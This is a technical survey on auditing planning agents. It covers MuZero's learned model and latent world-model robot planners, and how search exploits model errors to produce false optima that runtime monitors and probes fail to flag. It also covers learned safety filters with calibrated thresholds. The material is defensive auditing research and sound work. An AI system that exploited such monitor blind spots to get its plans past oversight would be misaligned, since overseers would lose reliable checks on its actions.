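Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that deterministic models can be enough for accurate one-step value predictions, even in environments with chance events. They also show that switching to a model with random outcomes doesn't solve the problem by itself. With such a model, MuZero's loss would compare a value sampled from the model with one sampled from reality. In the example, a perfectly accurate random model has an average squared error of 50, because the two samples disagree half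 the time. A model that always predicts 5 has an error of 25, so training favours the model that leaves out the risk. The researchers' correction subtracts the variance of the model's predictions, which is 25 for the accurate model and zero for the constant one, so both score 25.

### Decoding the latent states

Latent states can still carry a readable description of the game, but an auditor has to test for it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to simulate Atari games. Linear probes recovered object positions and the score from the models' activations, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. Unlike MuZero, these models have to reproduce the screen.

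In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen, and included its error in the agents' training loss, so training pushed the latent states to preserve the picture. The results show what latent states can hold when trained this way. To audit an ordinary MuZero agent, an auditor would have to train a probe on its unchanged latent states instead.

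For positions like those from late in training, the decoded Go and Gomoku boards showed the stones in the right places. The boards stayed clear for a few predicted moves but were blurred after 20. The Atari pictures were worse from the start and got much worse beyond five steps, the number used in training. Decoding was also poor for positions typical of early training, which the final agents no longer encountered.

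The decoder couldn't show the ball in Breakout even before any prediction, although the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to an error averaged over the whole picture. A failed decoding is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

One decoded Gomoku tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point, and lines that continued after Black had won. In one of these lines, White also completed five in a row, but the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten moves after the game had ended. An auditor would have been wrong to dismiss the agent's choice because its tree contained impossible positions, since those positions had roughly the right values.

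Planning also offsets some of the errors that build up with depth, because the search averages many values. In Go, the average of 15 or 30 successive predictions was much more accurate than a single deep prediction. Errors with opposite signs partly cancel, so +0.3 and −0.2 average to +0.05. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which fits errors that mostly have the same sign, since +0.3 and +0.2 average to +0.25. Guei and colleagues measured these averages along games the agents had actually played. A search returns more often to moves with high values, so its averages could include more overestimates than theirs did.

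The effect of larger searches varied by game. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once searches ran to thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero's learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect one in Go, even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training, while its Atari scores levelled off at about 100 simulations.

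### Where the model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model really is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions from a given state, they define the value prediction error as

|(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁)|

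where each r is a real reward and each u the reward that the model predicts for the same step. For a policy, they average the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce and then take the absolute value.

Because the values are averaged over sequences before they are compared, a policy's error can be zero even when the predictions for individual sequences are badly wrong. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two sequences with true values of 5 and 6, and the model predicts 7 and 4. Both averages are 5.5, so the error is zero, but a planner that picks the sequence with the highest predicted value will pick the worse one. An auditor should also ask for the errors on individual sequences.

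Over short horizons, the models' predictions about the agents' own behaviour were almost exactly right, but the errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

He and colleagues then measured the model's error on every possible short sequence of actions, such as all 256 sequences of eight pushes in Cart Pole. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were far off about later, better policies. If a model's estimates don't show that a policy is better,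 the model can't help a search find it.

Besides saving time, the policy prior limits errors by keeping the search where the model is accurate. When the researchers replaced it with a uniform prior in Cart Pole, the search strayed further from the agent's usual actions and its simulated sequences had larger errors. An auditor will often want to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual and dangerous, but MuZero's model is least reliable for such actions.

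### The dispute over search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated three uses of search in MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020): computing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions during evaluation. They tested eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Atari games and simulated robots. The table shows median scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

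| Use of search | Score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and for choosing actions at evaluation | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, whose results the prior had learned. In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, search at evaluation added 7.4 percentage points. Only Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum) and Go benefited strongly. Using 625 simulations, more than ten times the usual number in most tasks, lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

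He and colleagues found that search substantially improved on the prior in all three of their tasks, throughout training. The two studies share no tasks, so both results can be right. He and colleagues also caution that the gain may come partly from the value network, which rates the positions at the edge of the tree. When they replaced its ratings with random continuations inside the model, search still beat the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

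Later work on continuous control suggests that model accuracy is even less decisive. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares TD-MPC2, which plans with predicted rewards and values as MuZero does, with MR.Q, which learns a similar model but normally acts through an explicit policy. The same planner lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12, although their models were about equally accurate. The agents also used the planner during training, so these figures don't isolate its effect on the final decisions.

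Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. The value network learns to evaluate the policy network's actions, but the planner chooses different ones. Taking the lowest estimate from ten value networks greatly reduced the problem, and the resulting agent had the best results on three of four benchmarks.

An inaccurate model can also go unnoticed because other parts of the agent make up for it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. Agents whose predicted latent states matched those computed from later observations did as well as before. For agents trained on camera images of a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the two hardly matched, and scores dropped sharply. In a version trained on 30 tasks, the score on a task was unrelated to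 how accurately the model predicted 30 steps ahead, so a high score is no evidence that an agent's model is accurate.

### Measuring what search adds

An auditor can measure the contribution of search in any agent that has a policy prior by running it in three ways on the same starting states:

1. Let the prior act alone.
2. Search with the learned model.
3. Search with the true model, meaning a simulator or the rules of the game, using the same planner and budget.

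If the scores are 60, 70 and 95, search adds 10 points and would add another 25 if the model had no errors. If they are 94, 95 and 96, the prior explains nearly all of the agent's performance, and the search tree will reveal little about why it does well. Repeating runs 2 and 3 with several search budgets shows whether more search helps or exploits the model's errors.

How the prior chooses actions in run 1 affects how much search appears to help. He et al. sampled actions from the prior's probabilities. A prior that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 then errs in one decision out of ten, but it would never err if it always took its most probable action. A search that merely concentrated its visits on that action would therefore appear to improve decisions a lot. Running the prior both ways separates this effect from the discovery of better actions.

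Run 3 also has complications. Hamrick and colleagues found that replacing the learned model with a simulator typically raised scores by only about two points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator had information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The value network can also be wrong even when the model is perfect. When they replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, performance collapsed even with the simulator. They suspect that the value network is unreliable for actions with low prior probability. A fourth run with a uniform prior would expose this dependence on the prior.

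Even with perfect values, an unguided search can fail. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the others make the reward unreachable. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of finding the right one, as with the 1-in-1,000 target in the first section. For sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. A poor result in the fourth run is therefore evidence against the value network only if the search budget was large enough to find a good plan.

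Average scores can also hide a few important decisions. If the search overrules the prior in 1% of decisions, it does so five times in a 500-step episode, and one of those might prevent a crash. The auditor should log each such case and, where a simulator allows it, try both the search's action and the prior's from the same state.

It also helps to check whether the candidate actions differ enough for the choice to matter. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) applies this check to Cosmos Policy, a robot system that can generate several candidate actions and score them. In 82% of states, all the candidates led to the same outcome. Choosing with hindsight would have raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and choosing by the system's learned scores did 1.7 points worse than choosing at random. The researchers also found a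 rendering fault that corrupted images more often when the system did more planning. An auditor who didn't check the images could have blamed the planner for a drop in performance caused by the fault.

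## Robots that plan in a latent world model

MuZero's search relies on a policy prior and a value network as well as a world model. Some robots plan with a world model alone, without an actor, reward or value estimate. Given a picture of the goal, they search for actions that the model predicts will lead there. They score these actions by the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal picture. Few planners have a simpler objective, so it is easier to trace a bad decision to the latent states, the predictor or the planner.

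LeCun co-authored papers on three such systems. All three use the idea behind his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a model predicts the latent state of the next image instead of the image itself.

- Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a predictor on top of DINOv2, an existing image network whose weights they left unchanged. A latent state has about 75,000 numbers, 384 for each of 196 patches of the image.
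- *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a larger system for real robot arms. Its image network learned from a huge collection of videos, and its predictor from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. A latent state has about 360,000 numbers.
- Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an image network and a predictor together. The whole model has 15 million parameters, and a latent state has only 192 numbers.

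### One planning step

In the simulated task Push-T, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal image. LeWorldModel plans as follows:

1. The image network turns the current camera image into a latent state z₀ and the goal image into z_g.
2. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws 300 candidate plans. Each has 25 movements, in five blocks of five.
3. The predictor takes z₀ and the first block and returns a predicted latent state ẑ₁. It then takes ẑ₁ and the second block, and continues until it reaches ẑ₅.
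4. The planner gives each candidate the cost |ẑ₅ − z_g|², the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal's latent state.
5. CEM refits its distribution to the 30 cheapest candidates and repeats. After 30 iterations, the robot executes all 25 movements of the resulting plan, takes a new image and plans again.

DINO-WM uses the same kind of cost function. V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. In the robot tests, it planned one action at a time.

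The cost depends only on the last predicted state, so a plan that knocks over a glass on the way gets the same cost as a careful one if the model predicts the same final state for both. LeCun's design adds guardrail costs at every step, but none of these three cost functions includes any.

### What the robots can do

| System | Task | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall: steer through a door (simulated) | 96% | 50 |
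| DINO-WM | Push-T (simulated) | 90% | 50 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T (simulated) | 96% | 50 for each of three trained models |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | grasp a cup / a box (real) | 65% / 25% | 20 each |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | pick up and place a cup / a box (real) | 80% / 65% | 20 each |

The V-JEPA 2-AC results come from robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the model's training data. Octo, an earlier robot policy, had success rates of only 15% and 10% on the two pick-and-place tasks after further training on the same collection of recordings.

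These success rates depend on considerable help. The goals for LeWorldModel lay 25 movements ahead in recorded trajectories, so a single plan could reach them. For pick-and-place, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2-AC two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between images on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. An auditor would have to repeat the tests with the camera where the robot's owner will put it.

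V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action, with 800 candidates in each of ten iterations. DINO-WM took 53 seconds to plan with 100 candidates in each of ten iterations. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. An audit that replays 10,000 decisions takes less than three hours at one second per decision, but almost two days at 16 seconds.

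*V-JEPA 2* also includes a map of part of the energy landscape for one reaching task. The mapped part is smooth and has a single minimum at a movement of about 5 cm, but the correct movement is 10 cm in the same direction. A robot that replans after every action can make up for a movement that is too short. The map covers one situation and leaves out vertical movements, so it can't rule out a false optimum elsewhere.

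### Executing the plan after every iteration

When a robot replans, its success rate can hide the failures of individual searches. Tian and colleagues therefore ran CEM once on each problem and executed the plan from every iteration in a simulator, always from the same starting state. They compared each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, which is computed from the latent state of the robot's actual final image.

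On 148 Wall problems, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered the success rate to 0.28. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems solved at some iteration that its final plan fails. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of them (52%). The two plans could be compared directly in 61 of these cases, and in all 61 the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so it was a false optimum.

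The test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include three world models and two planners, CEM and MPPI. MPPI averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that score better. The task made a large difference. DINO-WM with CEM lost more than half its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T.

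The adversarial rate can exaggerate the harm from a longer search, because a problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans succeeds, even by luck. On Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube, LeWorldModel with CEM lost 25 of the 152 problems it had solved. Its success rate fell only from 0.68 at the best iteration to 0.64 at the last, so gains on other problems offset most of the losses. The evidence of harm is much stronger on Wall, because the success rate itself fell by 17 percentage points.

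A simple remedy is to limit each movement to the range in the training data. On Wall, this raised the final success rate to 0.52. On Cube, it lowered success slightly and left the adversarial rate at 16%, because most of the bad plans there combine ordinary movements into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

### Why the prediction gives no warning

Tian and colleagues then asked whether any score could identify the failing plans without executing them. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

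| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest movement in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of movements outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted states. CEM selects plans whose predicted states look like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a last predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A runtime monitor that flags unfamiliar predicted states would therefore have missed nearly all of these plans.

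### The round-trip check

A plan lists the robot's movements and the latent states they are predicted to produce. The round-trip check compares the two. A small network estimates how far the robot moved between two consecutive latent states. If the plan specifies a movement of 10 units but the network estimates 4 from the predicted states, the plan and its prediction don't match.

The world models in the study predict one state for each block of five movements, so the network can recover the sum of the movements but not the individual ones. For example, the blocks (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) both end two units further on. In TwoRoom, a two-room maze, a network trained to predict the sum explained 96% of its variation, while one trained to predict each movement did no better than guessing the average.

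The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × r

where r is the squared difference between the planned sum and the recovered sum, averaged over the blocks. The weight λ is recalculated in every iteration so that the two terms vary by comparable amounts among the candidates. Suppose a false optimum has a predicted cost of 1 and an r of 2, while a good plan has a cost of 3 and an r of 0.1. With λ = 1 the totals are 3 and 3.1, so the planner still chooses the false optimum. With λ = 2 they are 5 and 3.2, and it chooses the good plan.

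The table shows how often each planner lost problems and the success rate of its final plan without and with the check. JEPA-WM is another released world model of the same kind.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
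| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
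| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved, five of them significantly. Success fell in five of the other six. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving those six as they are, so an engineer should measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. The check's network trains in minutes, and planning with it takes 0.2% to 3.1% longer.

The gains are smaller when the robot can replan. On Wall, the check raised success only from 0.88 to 0.89, partly because the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

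The check doesn't remove every false optimum, because the planner now searches for plans that score well on both the predicted cost and r. With the check, CEM on Wall still lost 10% of the problems it solved, and running it for 60 iterations instead of 30 reduced success from 0.76 to 0.65.

The network's training data also matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATM* that a predictor receives the action as an input and may carry it into the predicted state in a form that real latent states don't share. A network trained on predicted states could then recover the planned movement perfectly even if the prediction was wrong. The round-trip check avoids this by training the network on recorded images. Chen and colleagues propose training one network on real transitions and another on predicted transitions, then testing each on both kinds. On three tasks, how accurately a network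 could recover actions from real transitions tracked planning success much better than prediction error did.

### Faulty labels on Wall

The false optima on Wall came from faulty positions in the released training data. DINO-WM receives the agent's position as well as an image. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the position. CEM found plans that exploited this error with movements that were too large.

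After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, the final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test of 50 problems, the same amount of extra training on the faulty labels raised success only to 0.42. The check had reached 0.76 without any label correction, so it had made up for most of the success lost to the faulty labels.

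Before the correction, the model's error on held-out data looked normal because those data had the same fault. An auditor could have found the fault by comparing the stored positions with the images. Tian and colleagues traced the cause of the false optima only for Wall, so the cause of the losses on Cube and Reacher is unclear.

### Why low prediction error can mislead

In an extreme case, a model can predict well and be useless for planning. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps the latent states spread out. Without it, the image network can turn every image into nearly the same vector, which makes the next state trivial to predict. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that removing this term cut the prediction error by four orders of magnitude but lowered success on every task. If all latent states are nearly the same, every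 plan appears to end close to the goal.

Prediction error can also mislead when the model works well, because a planner only needs to rank actions correctly. Suppose a latent state is a single number and the goal is 10.

| | Real outcome | First model's prediction | Second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Action B | 2 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Average squared error | – | 9 | 0.36 |
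| Action chosen | B | B | A |

The second model's error is 25 times smaller, but it gets the order of the actions wrong. Min and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with an exact formula. If pⱼ is the predicted outcome of action j, zⱼ is the real one, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages over all the actions, then

average of |pⱼ − zⱼ|² = |p̄ − z̄|² + average of |(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)|²

The first term is an error that all the actions share, and the second is the error in the differences between them. The first model in the example has only the shared error, which can still make it choose the wrong action. If the goal were at 3, it would choose A, although B really ends closer.

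To find out which error matters more, Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, executing 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task. They then replaced one part of each prediction with its true value. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, correcting only the differences between actions still gave a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shared error. When they executed plans chosen by LeWorldModel in a separate study, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. An auditor therefore can't assume that either kind of error is unimportant.

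Reducing these errors through training hasn't yet clearly improved success. In one experiment on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the error in the differences between actions fell by 8%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points (uncertainty range −8.1 to +3.5). In TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues reduced the model's validation error from 0.066 to 0.012 by updating some of its internal statistics, but CEM's success went from 0.77 to 0.76.

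A tampered world model can also pass ordinary checks on clean data.

### Comparing predicted and realised costs

When a robot makes a bad choice, an auditor with a simulator can calculate two latent distances to the goal for every candidate the planner considered. The predicted distance is measured from the predicted latent state, and the realised distance from the latent state of the image that results when the simulator runs the candidate. If realised distances rank the candidates well and predicted distances don't, the error is in the predictor. If realised distances also rank them badly, a better predictor won't help, because latent distance itself is a poor measure of progress.

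Min and colleagues compared LeWorldModel's predicted and realised costs with the true physical distance to the goal, using 64 starting states per task. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On Reacher, the correlation was 0.46 for predicted costs and 0.98 for realised ones, so most of the disagreement came from prediction. On Push-T, it was 0.19 for predicted costs and only 0.63 for realised ones, so the latent distance was also imperfect. On Cube, both correlations were close to zero, and realised costs were equally uninformative for four other kinds of world model.

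The 30 candidates with the lowest predicted cost and the 30 with the lowest realised cost had only about three or four in common on each task. Two random selections of 30 from 300 would share three on average. However, all 300 candidates came from the last iteration of CEM, after earlier iterations had discarded the obviously bad plans. The predicted cost is probably more informative earlier in the search, since LeWorldModel still solves 64% of Cube problems with a single plan.

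Tian and colleagues measured this change during the search on Wall by executing 50 candidates from one iteration at a time. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, 44% did, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from model error. With the round-trip check, 80% carried over at iteration 20. An auditor who draws test plans only from the start of a search would overestimate how reliable the model is at the end.

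### How far ahead planning works

Even a perfect predictor can't guide a robot to a distant goal if the robot plans too few steps ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) compared an expert's next movements with 100 random alternatives and checked whether the model ranked the expert's in the top tenth. Models that predicted five steps ahead ranked them that high only for targets up to five to ten steps away, but the tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger had lower prediction error but was limited to targets at the same distance.

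They then replaced the world model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Over 16 simulated tasks, success with five-step plans fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so nearly all of the failure came from the score. To prepare for a grasp, a short plan may have to move the gripper away from its final position, and a planner that minimises distance will reject that plan. An auditor who saw only the learned model's failures might wrongly blame its predictions.

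The table shows how often robots completed the 16 tasks under different conditions, in 320 episodes each.

| Prediction length | Camera images | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | first image only | final goal | 23% |
| 5 steps | after every step | final goal | 30% |
| 30 steps, same computing | after every step | final goal | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computing | after every step | final goal | 52% |
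| 5 steps | after every step | subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same episode. Alrasheed and colleagues say that obtaining such subgoals without an expert is an open problem. The source of the subgoals also determines much of the route, so an auditor has to examine it as well as the planner. If another network generates the subgoals, that network acts much like a policy prior.

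Evidence from real robots is consistent with this but limited to recordings. On nearly 3,000 recorded episodes, the released V-JEPA 2-AC model's scores favoured the recorded actions for targets one step ahead but were close to chance at ten steps. The model was trained on a different kind of robot from the one in the recordings, which may explain part of the drop.

### What the latent states contain

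An auditor can't read a vector of 192 numbers directly. Maes and colleagues trained probes to estimate physical quantities from the latent states of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. Linear probes take a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, and nonlinear probes are small neural networks. The table shows the correlation between each probe's estimate and the true value.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
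|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Cube: cube position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cube: gripper rotation | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cube: cube rotation | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Probes easily recover positions from both models, but they found almost no information about gripper rotation in LeWorldModel. If a robot of this kind held a knife, a guardrail that read the blade's direction from the robot's latent state would be unreliable.

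Good probe results don't guarantee good planning. In TwoRoom, a linear probe recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996 from LeWorldModel and 0.824 from DINO-WM, yet DINO-WM planned better. The latent distance may give too little weight to a quantity that a probe can recover, or the predictor may predict that quantity inaccurately.

Probes also can't reveal whether a predicted state will come true. An accurate position probe applied to the last predicted state of a false optimum on Wall would probably place the agent near the goal, because the model predicts that the agent will end up there. A safety classifier that reads predicted latent states has the same limitation.

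Each probe tests only for a property that someone chose to look for. A picture of the predicted future could show something unexpected, such as a hand in the way, but these systems plan without a decoder. Training the model to reconstruct images as well reduced success on Push-T from 96% to 86% for LeWorldModel and from 92% to 80% for DINO-WM. Both teams instead trained a decoder separately, which leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged. LeWorldModel's decoded predictions show the general scene and the cube's movement but lose the gripper's angle, as the probe results would suggest.

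An auditor who relies on a decoder has to trust a second network. The decoder learns from the latent states of real images, so it may draw a plausible picture for a predicted state that no real scene would produce. Looking up the training image whose latent state is closest to the prediction is safer, but it can show only scenes already in the data.

Once the robot moves, it can compare its prediction with the camera image. Maes and colleagues tested how much sudden changes in three simulated tasks affected this difference, which they call surprise. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly when an object jumped to a random position, but not when an object changed colour. A monitor based on surprise could stop a robot soon after a plan starts to go wrong. But it might miss a warning light turning red, and it would react late if the robot executes 25 movements before comparing its prediction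 with the camera image again.

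## A cooking robot with learned safety constraints

The planners in the previous section have no guardrails, and their latent states can leave out information a guardrail would need. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm learned guardrails for two cooking tasks. In one, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. In the other, it tips an opaque bottle that may contain rice and must not spill any.

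### How the filter works

The researchers recorded the arm 180 times with wax and 650 times with the bottle, and labelled each moment safe or unsafe. An infrared camera supplied the labels for the wax. For the bottle, they labelled a moment unsafe once more than five spilled grains of rice were visible. They trained a world model on each set of recordings, together with a classifier ℓ(z) that returns a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for unsafe states. The classifier learned from the labels, so the researchers didn't have to write a formula for a spill.

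A safety filter uses the classifier to check actions before the arm executes them. In the wax task, the filter has its own critic:

Q(z, a) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and max Q(z′, a′)

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. This critic estimates the lowest safety margin the arm will reach if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards, rather than total reward. Suppose the margin is now 0.6. Wax keeps melting for a while after the arm lifts the pan, so the margin falls to 0.4 if the arm lifts the pan now and to 0.2 if it waits one more step. The study's threshold is 0.3, so the filter rejects waiting and substitutes the action with the highest Q. A second network supplies that action, so the fallback is an explicit policy that an auditor should test separately.

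In the rice task, the robot can check a proposed motion without a safety critic. The world model predicts the motion's result over 16 time steps, and the classifier gives a probability of failure at each predicted state. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the arm stays still.

### Overheating wax

By default, the arm left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The table shows 20 trials of each version. An infrared brightness of 0.75 corresponds to 72°C.

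| Images the model receives | Images it learns to predict | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| colour and infrared | colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| colour | colour and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

A colour camera doesn't measure heat. Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removes only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image. A probe on the colour images was right 87% of the time, but mainly because most moments were safe. Its accuracy was 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

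The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy left the pan where it was. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. A fallback policy trained on such predictions isn't rewarded for lifting the pan.

A simulated vehicle on a hotplate looked burnt in colour images only after it had left the plate. A filter that used only colour images therefore learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. Staying there was a false optimum of the safety score itself. A filter that also used infrared images drove the vehicle off the plate in time.

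The last row of the table shows the first remedy. The model receives only colour images but has to predict infrared ones during training, so the finished robot needs no infrared camera. This improved the model's predictions of whether a motion would lead to overheating, raising the F1 score from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the model that receives infrared images, but it didn't help the model read the current temperature. The arm learned to lift the pan but still couldn't tell when, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures. An auditor who counted only lifts would rate the last two filters as equally good.

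### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice task, the colour camera shows a failure once it has happened, but a full bottle looks the same as an empty one until rice comes out. The researchers switched off the filter and recorded 50 spills from a filled bottle. For more than half of the motions that caused them, the colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

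The second remedy uses conformal calibration to set the filter's threshold from these errors. The researchers chose to let through at most about 12% of spills. They ranked the 50 predicted probabilities and used the sixth-lowest as the threshold, which was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. If a new spill is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, the chance that its prediction is below the sixth-lowest is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

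With the new thresholds, each filter let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a filled bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration therefore gave the worse, colour-only model the same spill rate as the better one, but only by making it block most harmless pours.

### Certificates that don't depend on the search

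Calibration limits how often a filter makes a mistake. Control theory can sometimes prove that a violation never happens, whatever planner the agent uses. The proof assumes that the state x changes according to a known equation,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the action. A control barrier function B, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or positive, it must also satisfy

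max over u of dB/dt ≥ −αB(x)

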